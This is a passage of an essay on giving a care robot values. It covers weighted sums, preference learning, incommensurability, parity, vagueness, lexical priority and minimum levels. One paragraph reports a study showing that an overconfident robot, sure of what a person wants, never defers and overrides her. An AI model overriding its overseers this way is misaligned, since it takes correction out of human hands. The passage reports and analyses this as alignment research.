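| 3. Religious belief; an antibiotic against minor complications | accept | 0.13 | 2.37 |
| 4. False rumours; a medicine that only eases symptoms | accept | −0.24 | 0.24 |
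| 5. Denial of having cancer; chemotherapy that adds a few months | try again | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| 6. Depression; simple surgery to remove a growth on the face | try again | 0.02 | −0.02 |

(These totals follow from the formula. Some of the published ones differ by a few hundredths, which doesn't affect any verdict.)

The program agrees with the experts in all six cases, but in the second case it needs the extra rule to do so. Without the rule, accepting that patient's decision would score −0.26 and the program would try again. Pontier and Hoorn acknowledge that this fits the Andersons' complaint about weights.

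No other positive weights would have worked without the rule, because cases 2 and 5 place incompatible conditions on them. Suppose the weight on autonomy stays at 1 and the other two weights sum to *s*. In case 2, accepting scores 1 − *s* and trying again scores *s* − 0.5, so accepting scores higher only if *s* is below 0.75. In case 5, trying again scores 0.5*s* − 0.5 and accepting scores 0.5 − 0.5*s*, so trying again scores higher only if *s* is above 1.

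But the problem may lie in the scores rather than the weighted sum. Adding 2 to an action that scores 1 for autonomy is the same as scoring it 3, and with that score an ordinary weighted sum gets all six cases right. The experts apparently think the gap between a partly and a fully autonomous decision is much bigger than the original scale allowed. So a program that learns weights but takes its scores as given may find no weights that work, even though a different scale would have solved the problem.

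Many different weights also fit the six verdicts. With the extra rule, the program agrees with the experts whenever the weight on beneficence is between 0.5 and 1 and the weights on beneficence and non-maleficence add up to between 1 and 1.75. For instance, beneficence could have a weight of 0.9 and non-maleficence 0.3, which reverses their order. The experts' verdicts therefore do not show that avoiding harm matters more than helping. Pontier and Hoorn had to get that from the ranking. Their beneficence weight of 0.52 is also just above the lower limit, and at 0.49 the program would accept the depressed patient's refusal in case 6.

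Pontier and Hoorn add that experts may not speak for everybody, and that most laypeople might want to press the religious patient in case 2 to take the antibiotic. Reactions to robots can differ even within one profession: staff on a post-natal ward loved a hospital robot that staff on an oncology ward found so rude and annoying that they kicked it. If different groups would supply different weights, designers also have to decide whose judgements to use.

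### What one choice reveals

Designers can infer a carer's weights from her choices in the same way as a robot's. If she plays with the child instead of giving the child a sweet, and education and health share the remaining weight equally, we know only that her weight on pleasure is below 0.6. Without assuming an equal split, we learn even less, because a carer who cared only about education or only about health would also have played.

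The designers can narrow the range by offering her other options. Say that dancing to music scores 8 for pleasure, 3 for education and 6 for health. Compared with playing, it gives two more points of pleasure and two fewer of education. If she prefers dancing, her weight on pleasure must be above 0.33, so it is between 0.33 and 0.6. Each well-chosen question could halve the remaining range, and ten would in principle determine the weight to within a thousandth.

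Inferring a weight from a carer's choices assumes that she has one weight, that she never makes mistakes and that the scores for pleasure, education and health cover everything that influenced her. But she may give the child a sweet because she wants ten minutes of quiet. Designers who don't score her quiet would wrongly conclude that she puts a high weight on the child's pleasure.

To allow for mistakes, many learning algorithms use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person will prefer one option to another:

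probability of choosing play = e^(total for play) / (e^(total for play) + e^(total for sweet))

A carer with a weight of 0.33 on pleasure gives play a lead of 2 points and should choose it about 88% of the time. With a weight of 0.5, the lead falls to 0.75 and she should choose play about 68% of the time. The designers can therefore infer her weight from how often she chooses play, but they also need to know how error-prone she is. If she is careful enough that each point of difference counts double, choosing play 68% of the time implies a weight of 0.55.

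### Learning the weights of a whole society

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) use this model to learn many people's weights at once. They define a person's value system as a ranking of possible courses of action, and assume that a weighted sum can represent this ranking, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. On this definition, a parent with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a different value system from one with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

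They separate these weights from what they call the grounding, which determines how well each course of action serves each value. They assume that people in a society nearly agree about the grounding, for example about which games are educational, and disagree mainly about the weights. A society's value system then consists of a shared grounding, a few sets of weights, and an assignment of each person to one of the sets.

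The training works roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm shows people pairs of action sequences. For each pair, a person says which sequence serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. They can also answer that they are indifferent.
2. From the answers about single values, neural networks learn a separate reward for each value.
3. The algorithm puts each person in the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences. It then adjusts the weights and rewards to fit the answers better, and repeats.
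4. Using multi-objective reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error with a separate reward for each objective, it learns how to act on each group's weights. As it learns, it keeps asking people about the new behaviour it is trying out.

The new questions matter because rewards that fit a fixed set of old examples may still mislead a machine once it starts to act.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated environments. In the first, which has 400 states and five actions, firefighters deal with a burning building. They can be more or less faithful to two values, professionalism and "proximity", which means saving lives above all else. This environment had a simulated society of 15 people with five value systems. In the second environment, a car tries to reach its destination while respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads. Its simulated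 society had 28 people with 14 value systems.

The table gives the average share of comparisons in which a group's weights ranked two sequences the same way its members did. The researchers had held these comparisons back from the training data.

| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithm | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Existing algorithm that does not look for groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| The team's earlier algorithm, with no new questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |

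The new algorithm did best in both environments, but its lead over the existing one was small in the car test. It matched the simulated people's judgements about professionalism 97% of the time, but their judgements about comfort in the car only 75%. It divided the simulated people into four or five groups in the firefighter environment and four to six in the car environment. Acting on the weights was harder than learning them. In the firefighter environment, on average only 47% of the groups' weights led to undominated behaviour, meaning that no other option matched it on every value and beat it on at least one. The remaining weights led to behaviour that came close.

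The researchers gave each simulated person a fixed set of weights and generated the answers from it. These tests therefore show that the algorithm can recover such weights where they exist, but not that real people have them. The same team has applied an earlier version of the algorithm to real data on one-off decisions. For future work they suggest value systems that are nonlinear or depend on context, so they do not seem to think that one set of weights per person will always be enough.

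### Choosing and matching

Fischer found that people's weights depend on how an analyst asks for them, and inferring the weights from choices does not avoid the problem. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), the psychologists Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared two ways of asking. In one problem, participants imagined that they were executives choosing between two candidates for production engineer. They read that technical knowledge and human relations were both important for the job, but technical knowledge more so.

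| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Human relations |
|---|---|---|
| X | 86 | 76 |
| Y | 78 | 91 |

One group chose a candidate, and 65% of them chose X. Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw the same table with one of the four scores missing and filled in the number that would make the candidates equally suitable. Their answers imply a preference. For example, someone who writes 85 for Y's human relations must prefer the real Y, who scored 91. By this measure, only 34% preferred X.

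X is 8 points ahead on technical knowledge and Y is 15 points ahead on human relations, so a weighted average favours X only if technical knowledge has a weight above 15/23, or about 0.65. Most people's weight appears to be above 0.65 when inferred from the choices, but below it when inferred from the matching task.

The gap was even larger in a problem about road deaths. Participants read that about 600 people die in traffic accidents in Israel each year, and compared a programme that would reduce the number to 500 for $55 million with one that would reduce it to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds chose the more expensive programme, but only 4% of the answers in the matching task favoured it. The more expensive programme saves 70 more people for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. So most people seem to value a life at more than that when choosing, but almost everyone seems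 to value it at less when matching.

Tversky and his co-authors suggest this happens because people often choose the option that is better on the more important dimension, which is easy to do and justify. In matching, they have to work out how much of one dimension is worth a given amount of the other. The weights therefore depend on which task people are given.

This is a serious problem for designers who hope to discover weights that parents already have. Parents who think health matters most may choose play over the sweet because play is healthier, and then give answers in a matching task that imply they should have chosen the sweet. The designers could rely on choices because the robot will have to choose. But if parents use a shortcut when they choose, it isn't obvious that the robot should copy it. The designers could instead rely on matching because it makes parents think about amounts,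 but parents may find such questions strange and answer them carelessly.

A defender of learned weights can reply that the method mattered in these experiments because the options were close. If X had been 30 points ahead on technical knowledge and Y only 2 points ahead on human relations, both methods would surely have favoured X. The defender can conclude that people do have rough exchange rates, and that designers can ask in both ways and use the gap between the answers to measure how rough those rates are. This seems right to me, but it gives designers a range of weights instead of a single one.

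### When people have no preference

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object to how researchers collect people's choices. To train a language model, for example, researchers usually show a person two answers and make her pick one. She can't say that she is unable to compare them, so the data contain a preference even if she has none.

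Benavoli and his co-authors suggest that a person in this position may combine her competing values with a weight that varies from one choice to the next. Suppose a carer's weight on pleasure averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She chooses play whenever the weight is below 0.6, which is about 69% of the time. A carer with a fixed weight of 0.5 who makes the mistakes that the Bradley–Terry model predicts would choose play about 68% of the time. Designers who saw only their choices between play and the sweet could hardly tell the two carers apart.

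They could tell the two carers apart by offering a choice with no trade-off, such as one between the usual game and a game that scores one point less on every dimension. The carer whose weight varies will always choose the usual game, because it scores higher whatever the weights. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the other carer will choose the worse game about 27% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues therefore deny that the carer whose weight varies is irrational, although she looks irrational to a robot that assumes she has one fixed weight.

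They argue that this can make a robot less willing to accept supervision. In their model, a robot can act immediately, do nothing or defer to a human. They prove that if the robot is certain about what the human wants but thinks she makes mistakes, deferring is never its best option. Forced choices make a rational person look as if she makes mistakes, so a robot that is certain of its estimate will override her. But the robot must also be overconfident for this to happen. If it remains uncertain about what she wants, deferring can still be best.

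Benavoli and his co-authors conclude that current procedures for aligning AI with human preferences are flawed from the start. However, much of the flaw they describe is in the questionnaire, which forces people to choose between options. They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, which removes the problem in their model. The robot then has to learn several utilities for each person instead of one, which is harder and which they expect will make it defer more often.

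An "indifferent" button, like the one in the study of simulated societies, is not enough, because a carer may be unable to compare the options. If she is exactly indifferent between play and the sweet, her weight on pleasure is exactly 0.6, and she should prefer a sweet that is even slightly tastier. If she can't compare the two, she may still be unable to after such a small improvement. If designers record her answer as indifference, they assign her an exact weight that she doesn't have.

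Adding a "can't compare" button also has a drawback, since some people will press it to avoid thinking. But their other answers are still informative. Suppose a parent ranks play above the biscuit that scores 8 for pleasure and below the birthday cake that scores 10, but says she can't compare it with the sweet that scores 9. Her two definite answers put the weight on pleasure between 0.53 and 0.69. If the designers had forced her to answer the third question, they would have narrowed that range to one side of 0.6 based on a preference she said she didn't have.

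## The case that no exact weights are correct

A parent who says she can't compare play with the sweet may only need more time to think. But many philosophers think that in choices like hers, someone could know everything relevant about the child, think as carefully as possible, and still correctly conclude that neither option is better and that the two are not exactly equal. If this is true of play and the sweet, no exact weight on pleasure is correct, because every exact weight makes one of them better or makes them equal.

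### What "incommensurable" means

Philosophers usually discuss these cases as examples of incommensurable values. The word suggests the lack of a common measure, but Ruth Chang warns in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that philosophers have used it for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. An earlier version of the entry used "incommensurable" for values, such as liberty and equality, and "incomparable" for options. Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s shaped much of the debate, used the two words interchangeably.

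Even if no common unit measures the values of pleasure and education, the choice between play and the sweet need not be hard. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a shopper choosing between two bundles, one with three apples and four oranges, the other with one apple and seven oranges. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but the shopper may still be exactly indifferent between the bundles or clearly prefer one. Anyone who denies that an exact exchange rate is correct therefore needs a further argument about the options themselves.

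### The small improvement argument

Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But they don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly better legal career would not then seem better than the musical one. Applied to the robot, the argument runs as follows:

1. The sweet is neither better nor worse for the child than play.
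2. A slightly tastier sweet, otherwise the same, is better than the original sweet.
3. The slightly tastier sweet is not better than play.
4. So the original sweet is not better than play, not worse, and not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. If two sticks are exactly the same length and someone adds a millimetre to one, it becomes longer than the other. The second premise is hard to deny, at least if the extra taste has no bad effects. The third relies on the idea that if a sweet and a game are too different for us to rank, a bit more strawberry flavour won't help. Critics mostly attack the first premise.

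According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and attributed it to Howard Raiffa, who later co-wrote the classic account of how to find people's exact weights.

### Why a weighted average cannot register a hard choice

At the switching point of 0.6, the two options tie at 5.80. Raising the sweet's pleasure score from 9 to 9.01 lifts its total to 5.806 and breaks the tie, as would any other improvement, however small. At every other weight, one option is already ahead. A robot with fixed weights can therefore only judge the first option better, the second better, or the two equal, and none of these verdicts fits a hard choice.

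As Wang explains, any single overall score presupposes a complete ranking of the options. Choosing the weights more carefully or using a more complicated formula would therefore not help.

Close totals don't make a choice hard unless the options are also good in different ways. If a designer told the robot to treat any two totals within half a point of each other as a hard choice, it would treat choosing between a sweet and a slightly tastier one as hard. That choice is easy, because the sweets differ only in taste.

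The robot could instead drop the weights and list the undominated options. Play and the sweet would both be on the list, since each beats the other on something. But so would many options that are easy to compare. Suppose one afternoon scores 10 for pleasure and 0 for both education and health, and another scores 9.9 for pleasure and 10 for both education and health. Neither dominates the other, but any sensible parent would prefer the second. Wang makes this point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and explores using an ensemble to detect hard choices instead.

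### Ignorance

The simplest reply to the small improvement argument is that its first premise is false. On this view, either one option is better or they are exactly equal, and we can't tell which. The view also holds that a correct weight on pleasure exists, though nobody knows what it is.

This would explain why small improvements seem not to help. If the correct weight is 0.57, play scores 5.79 and the sweet 5.56. Raising the sweet's pleasure score to 9.2 brings its total to only 5.67, so it is still worse than play. A parent who could not tell that the original sweet was worse than play would not notice any change in how the two compare.

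In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) replies that ignorance can't explain every case. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. She also judges that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. She can hardly be ignorant of which drink tastes better to her.

The reply is weaker for the robot, because parents don't have that kind of authority over what is good for their child. Chang's second example is closer to the parents' situation. An appointments committee reads everything that two philosophers have written, consults other experts, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members don't feel uncertain, and they think their evidence supports this conclusion. Anyone who says they are wrong should explain why careful people make this mistake so often.

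Wang calls the ignorance view a minority position. Its main difficulty, at least for weights, is explaining what could make 0.57 correct rather than 0.58, since neither facts about the child nor a survey of parents seems able to do so. A defender can consistently reply that we may also be ignorant of what makes a weight correct, but this gives the designers no idea where to look.

### Incomparability

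Raz accepted the small improvement argument and concluded that in some cases no comparison holds between the options. If play and the sweet are incomparable, no exact weight is correct, and neither is a vaguer statement such as "they are about equally good". Raz could still agree that play is better than a sweet the child dislikes.

Raz also thought that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this is because part of being a companion is believing that companionship and money can't be compared. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would mean that people who give up companionship for money are acting against reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chang's objection that, on this view, incomparability depends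 on which social conventions a person takes part in.

Pleasure and education are probably not like this. A parent who lets a child skip piano practice to go to a birthday party has traded one for the other, and nobody thinks she has misunderstood what it is to be a parent. Raz's account would apply better if the robot's manufacturer offered to pay parents for each hour the robot showed their child advertisements.

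### Parity

Chang agrees that one option can be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another, but denies that the two must then be incomparable. She thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare. Her main example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. If the small improvement argument applies to them, neither was more creative and they were not equally creative.

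She then imagines Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so a composer can be compared with a sculptor. She next imagines a long line of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly different from the last in one respect. Chang claims that such a small change can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some fourth relation must.

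Chang allows an exception for comparisons that follow a strict rule instead of balancing one respect against another. Suppose one option is better than another only if it dominates it. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but a small change, raising the 9 in the second pair to 10, is enough to make the second pair better than the first.

The exception doesn't seem to cover the robot. A dull sweet that scores 1 for pleasure, with the usual 0 for education and 2 for health, is worse than play on every dimension. The dominance rule makes it incomparable with play as soon as its pleasure score rises above 6. But a sweet that scores 6.01 gives the child a hundredth of a point more pleasure than play, with five points less education and four points less health. Almost any parent would say it is worse. Parents do balance these things against each other, even if they can't always say which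 option is better.

A more serious objection is that Chang's chain of sculptors resembles an ancient paradox, the sorites. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether Chang's argument is a sorites. If it is, each step looks convincing only because "comparable" has no sharp boundary, and the chain does not show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

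Parity also means that no exact weight is correct, but it doesn't imply that all weights are equally good. Chang thinks that people who disagree about whether originality matters more than clarity in philosophy have a real disagreement, with reasons on both sides. Parents who disagree about whether pleasure matters more than education could say the same about their disagreement.

### Vagueness

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks that hard choices arise because "better than" is vague. "Bald" is vague in the same way, since some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, describe Broome's example of comparing Stonehenge with a series of possible churches, ordered from least to most impressive. Those near the bottom are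 less impressive than Stonehenge, and those near the top are more impressive. For the churches in between, it is indeterminate whether they are more impressive than Stonehenge. A slightly more impressive church may still be among them, which explains why small improvements don't settle hard choices.

On a common version of this view, play is either better for the child than the sweet, worse, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Each acceptable way of making "better for the child" precise would give its own exact weight. The claim that a correct weight exists then has some truth in it, as does the claim that a certain number of hairs is the fewest a man can have without being bald. But no particular weight is definitely the right one, and research would not reveal one.

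One attraction of the vagueness view is that it explains hard choices without adding a new relation, since everybody accepts that some words are vague. Chang has since agreed that the small improvement argument alone doesn't rule it out. She rejects it because people may settle borderline cases, but not hard choices, by stipulation. Suppose Jack and Jill must each classify Herbert, who is borderline bald, as "bald" or "not bald". Either could flip a coin, and if their answers differed, they would have no real disagreement. But if they had to say whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making many people happy, flipping a coin would be inappropriate, and they would give each other reasons.

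The difference is real, but it may only show that people care more about morality than about hair, since they also argue seriously over borderline cases of "cruel". Chang answers that existing theories of vagueness all allow people to settle borderline cases by stipulation, so anyone who calls hard choices vague needs a new theory. That seems a fair challenge, but a defender of vagueness could reasonably try to develop one.

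### A range of permissible weights

The most useful model for a designer replaces the single weight with a set of weights. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) start from the idea that one thing is better than another if people ought to prefer it. They think that there are often several acceptable ways of weighing different considerations, and that each leads to its own permissible ranking of the options. They then define the relations as follows:

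- A is better than B if every permissible ranking puts A above B.
- A and B are equally good if every permissible ranking puts them level.
- A and B are incommensurable if permissible rankings disagree about them.

Suppose any weight on pleasure from 0.5 to 0.7 is permissible, with education and health sharing the rest equally. The table shows which option wins as the sweet's pleasure score rises. The last column gives the share of this weight range in which the sweet wins.

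| Sweet's pleasure score | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.6 | Weight of 0.7 | Share for sweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | play | play | play | 0% |
| 8 | play | play | sweet | 4% |
| 9 | play | tie | sweet | 50% |
| 10 | play | sweet | sweet | 85% |

Play ranks above the original sweet, which scores 9, under some permissible weights and below it under others. This remains true when the sweet's score rises to 10, although the new sweet ranks above the old one under every permissible weight. This is the pattern in the small improvement argument, and it appears even though each weight produces an ordinary, complete ranking. A big enough improvement settles the choice. If the sweet scored 10 for pleasure and 4 for health, it would rank above play at every weight in the range.

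The model also allows for degrees. Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that it is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, perhaps a little easier to compare Einstein with Chopin, and very easy to compare him with Salieri. They call A "almost better" than B if A ranks above B in nearly all the permissible rankings. Play is almost better than the sweet that scores 8, because play ranks higher in 96% of the range.

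These percentages depend on how the designers measure the range. A range of weights from 0.5 to 0.7 is equivalent to exchange rates from 2 to about 4.67 points of education for one point of pleasure. The original sweet wins when the rate is above 3, which covers 50% of the range of weights but about 62% of the range of exchange rates. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some rankings to count for more than others, and choose how much each counts by working backwards from judgements about cases. They don't expect this to produce a unique set of numbers. The degrees therefore describe how hard a choice seems, and someone who has no view can't use them to find out how hard it is.

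The same calculation fits other explanations of hard choices. Someone who favours vagueness can read the weights from 0.5 to 0.7 as acceptable ways of making "better" precise, and Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that they have not refuted this reading. Someone who favours ignorance can read them as guesses about the one correct weight. The readings differ most in what they imply about further research. If the range represents ignorance, the designers should hope to narrow it to one weight, but narrowing it that far would be a mistake if several weights are permissible.

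### Why 0.5 and 0.7?

A critic of exact weights may object to this model too. It doesn't require 0.6 to be the correct weight, but it makes 0.7 permissible and 0.71 impermissible, which looks just as exact and arbitrary. The ends of the range also affect the verdicts. Play is better than a sweet that scores 7.9 for pleasure if the upper end is 0.7, but the choice between them is hard if the upper end is 0.71.

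Hájek and Rabinowicz would allow the set of permissible rankings to have vague boundaries. One acceptable range might run from 0.5 to 0.7, and another from 0.47 to 0.72. The choice between play and the original sweet is hard on all such ranges. For the sweet that scores 7.9, it is indeterminate whether play is better or the choice is hard, because the answer depends on which range is used.

Broome argues against combining vagueness with incommensurability in this way, using what he calls the collapsing principle. Roughly, if it is false that the sweet is better than play, but not false that play is better than the sweet, then play is better. With fuzzy edges, the sweet that scores 7.9 meets this condition, so the principle makes play definitely better and the fuzzy edge disappears. Since hardly anyone believes in perfectly sharp edges, Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague and that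 there is no incommensurability inside it. However, several philosophers have published counterexamples to the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about his conclusion.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also say that nobody should take every number in their model literally. A map may colour Australia purple, but no one infers that Australia is purple. The model's structure is what matters, for example that some improvements settle a choice and others don't. This is a good answer to a philosopher who wants to know whether hard choices exist, but it helps an engineer less, because the robot's program has to contain actual numbers for the ends of the range.

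Less depends on the exact ends of a range than on the exact value of a single weight. Moving a single weight from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the robot's verdict from "play is better" to "the sweet is better". Moving one end of a range by the same amount can make a hard choice easy or an easy choice hard, but it can't reverse a verdict about which option is better. A designer who is slightly wrong about the range will therefore make milder mistakes than one who is slightly wrong about a single weight near the switching point.

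### Can a machine compare unlike things?

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that even when choices are hard, machines can in principle compare options that differ in kind, as long as there is some respect in which to compare them. Nobody can say whether the number 54 or the colour green is tastier, because neither has a taste. But play and the sweet can both be good for a child, and a robot can compare them on that basis, even if being good for a child combines several dimensions and has no simple unit.

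They warn that the comparison would be complicated even if every choice had a right answer, because differences in value often don't match differences in the facts. A tenth sweet adds less to the afternoon than the first, some things matter only up to a threshold, and others can change in value with the context. A robot that recorded only how many minutes the child ran and how many words she heard would miss much of this, so its training data would also have to include people's evaluations.

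Laitinen and Sahlgren think that parity would make the task much harder, because it is not transitive. The original sweet may be on a par with play, and play on a par with the tastier sweet, but the tastier sweet is better than the original. If a machine could give each option a single score, the scores would determine every comparison. With parity, Laitinen and Sahlgren argue, the training data would have to record how each pair compares, much as a list of who loves whom can't be worked out from facts about each person separately. For 100 activities, a machine would need judgements about up to 4,950 pairs instead of 100 scores. They conclude that rival theories which keep comparisons transitive would be much easier for robots to use. (They also doubt that robots could settle hard choices by committing themselves to an option, as Chang thinks people can.)

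This conclusion seems too pessimistic about parity. In the model of permissible rankings, which Rabinowicz also uses to define parity, three scores for each activity and a range of weights determine how every pair of activities compares. The designers would still need people to say when they can't rank two options, but not for every pair. For example, if a parent definitely prefers play to any sweet that scores below about 7.9 for pleasure, and is unsure about sweets just above that, the upper end of her range is about 0.7.

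It may also be too optimistic about some of the rivals. On Broome's view, "it is indeterminate which is better" is not a transitive relation, although "better than" is. It can be indeterminate how play compares with each of two sweets even though one sweet is definitely better than the other. A machine that had to recognise vague cases would therefore face the same pattern as one that had to recognise parity. The ignorance view avoids this pattern by putting every option on a single scale, but a machine would then have to learn each option's position from people who, on that view, often can't tell which of two options is better.

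## The case against adding: priorities, minimum levels and context

A robot that uses a range of weights from 0.5 to 0.7 still multiplies scores by weights and adds the results, once for each weight in the range. Some critics think that adding is the mistake, and that no weights, exact or vague, can fix it.

### Putting health first

Suppose the robot could also help the child with a chemistry experiment that uses acid, without goggles. The experiment scores 10 for pleasure, 10 for education and 1 for health. With equal weights its total is 7, against 5.67 for play, so the robot chooses the experiment. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object to weighted sums because a high score on one dimension can mask a critical violation on another. They are writing about language models, where an answer might score high enough on helpfulness to make up for being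 dangerous.

A defender of adding could reply that the health score is wrong, because a serious risk to a child's eyesight should score far below 1 and a scale that stops at 0 can't go low enough. Correcting the score would probably fix the acid example. But whatever number the designers choose, enough fun and learning would still outweigh the risk, which the critics think should never happen.

Lexical priority rules out such trades. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If health comes first, education second and pleasure third, the robot compares the health scores and looks at education only if two options tie on health. Play scores higher on health than the sweet or the experiment, so the robot would play however much fun the others were.

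*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. When someone blocks its way, the robot can ask them to move, which delays it, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goal of arriving without delay comes last, so it asks and waits. For an urgent delivery, the designers can rank this goal above the second value. The robot then uses the horn, except near the operating theatre.

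With a ranking like this, a single value or set of values always explains why the robot preferred one plan to another. But Grandi and colleagues admit that their system is less able to express values that a plan can satisfy to some degree, rather than completely or not at all. Pleasure, education and health are all values of this kind.

Some values may also be too close in importance for a strict ranking. Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, therefore sorts values into layers called strata. No amount of a value in a lower stratum can outweigh a value in a higher one. Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it promotes Hal's life (+1) and demotes Carla's life and her property rights (−1 each). If Hal puts his own life in the top stratum and Carla's below it, he takes the insulin.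 If he puts both lives in the top stratum, taking it and leaving it both score 0 there, so he leaves it because taking it would demote her property rights.

Badea also allows weights within a stratum. If Hal's life had a weight of 1.1 and Carla's a weight of 1, Hal would take the insulin after all. Designers who use strata don't have to weigh lives against property, but they still have to weigh one life against another.

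If all the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, strict priority is equivalent to an extreme set of weights. For example, ranking health first, education second and pleasure third gives the same results as weights of 121, 11 and 1. One extra point of health adds 121 to the total, while ten extra points each of education and pleasure add 120. Designers who choose this ranking have in effect put 91% of the weight on health, whether or not they would have agreed to that number. Strict priority differs from every set of weights only if scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

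Strict priority is also least plausible in that case. Suppose building with blocks scores 6.01 for health, because the child is slightly less likely to trip over, and 1 for both pleasure and education. Strict priority ranks it above play, which scores 6 for health. If designers measure health finely enough, two options will almost never tie, so tiny differences in health risk will decide almost every choice, and the robot will almost never consider whether the child is enjoying herself or learning anything.

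Designers could try to ignore small differences, for example by letting health decide only when two options differ by more than half a point, and otherwise letting pleasure decide. But this can make the robot's preferences go round in a circle:

| Game | Health | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 3 |
| B | 5.6 | 5 |
| C | 5.2 | 7 |

The robot prefers B to A and C to B because each time the preferred game is more fun and its health score is only 0.4 lower. But it prefers A to C because C's health score is 0.8 lower than A's. Sorting health scores into fixed bands, such as good, acceptable and bad, avoids this circle because any two scores in the same band count as equal. The designers then have to decide where each band ends.

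Ignoring small probabilities has a different drawback, which is that small risks add up. A robot that disregards every risk below 1 in 10,000 may take 10,000 risks just under the limit, and it would then have about a 63% chance of causing at least one accident. Its designers could instead limit its total risk for the year, which seems sensible, but the robot would then have to weigh risk against fun again to decide which activities were worth using part of its allowance.

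### Minimum levels

A more moderate rule sets a minimum for health and gives it no further priority. The robot discards every option below the minimum and chooses among the rest in some other way. With a minimum of 3, the robot discards the sweet, which scores 2 for health, and chooses play. With a minimum of 2, both options pass. The sweet then wins by 9 to 6 if the robot compares only pleasure, but play wins if it uses a weighted average with equal weights. So designers who set a minimum may still have to choose weights.

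A minimum solves the problem of tiny differences, because blocks and play both pass easily and the robot can then consider other things. But if pleasure alone decides among the options that pass, large differences in health above the minimum stop mattering too. A game that scores 3 for health and 7 for pleasure would beat play, which scores 6 for both.

One objection is that a minimum of 3 is as arbitrary as a weight of 0.6. Raising the minimum from 2 to 2.01 switches the robot's choice from the sweet to play. A badly set minimum can also lead to worse mistakes than a badly set weight. Near the switching point of a weighted average, the two options have almost the same total, so little is lost by the designers' own standards if the robot picks the wrong one. But with a minimum of 3 for health, the robot would reject an afternoon that scored 2.99 for health and 10 for everything else in favour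 of one that scored 3 for health and 0 for everything else.

One reply is that a minimum concerns a single dimension, so evidence about that dimension can help set it. If a child is allergic to nuts, a doctor can say how much is dangerous, and nobody has to compare an allergic reaction with the pleasure of eating a praline. This works well when harm begins abruptly, but sugar damages teeth gradually. A parent who sets the minimum for health just low enough to allow one sweet a week has presumably already considered how much the child likes sweets.

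Another reply is that people can agree on a minimum more easily than on weights. Two parents who give pleasure weights of 0.3 and 0.65 disagree about the sweet, but both may reject anything that could put the child in hospital. This is a good reason to use minimum levels for serious dangers, but not for ordinary choices, where parents are likely to disagree about the minimum too.

The designers also need a plan for days when no option meets the minimum. If the child has a fever, every option might score below 3 for health, and a robot that followed the rule literally would do nothing. It could instead choose the option with the highest health score, for instance, but then health would have strict priority again when the child is ill.

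### Options that no weights select

A weighted average can also miss options that are reasonably good in every respect. Suppose that only pleasure and health matter, and that the robot can offer the child a sweet, help her brush her teeth or give her some fruit.

| Option | Pleasure | Health | Total if pleasure has weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
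| Brushing teeth | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Fruit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The fruit is undominated, since it is healthier than the sweet and more enjoyable than brushing. But no weights would make the robot choose it, because its total is always 4 and either the sweet or brushing always gets at least 5. If the fruit scored 5.1 on both dimensions, the robot would choose it, but only if the weight on pleasure were between 0.49 and 0.51.

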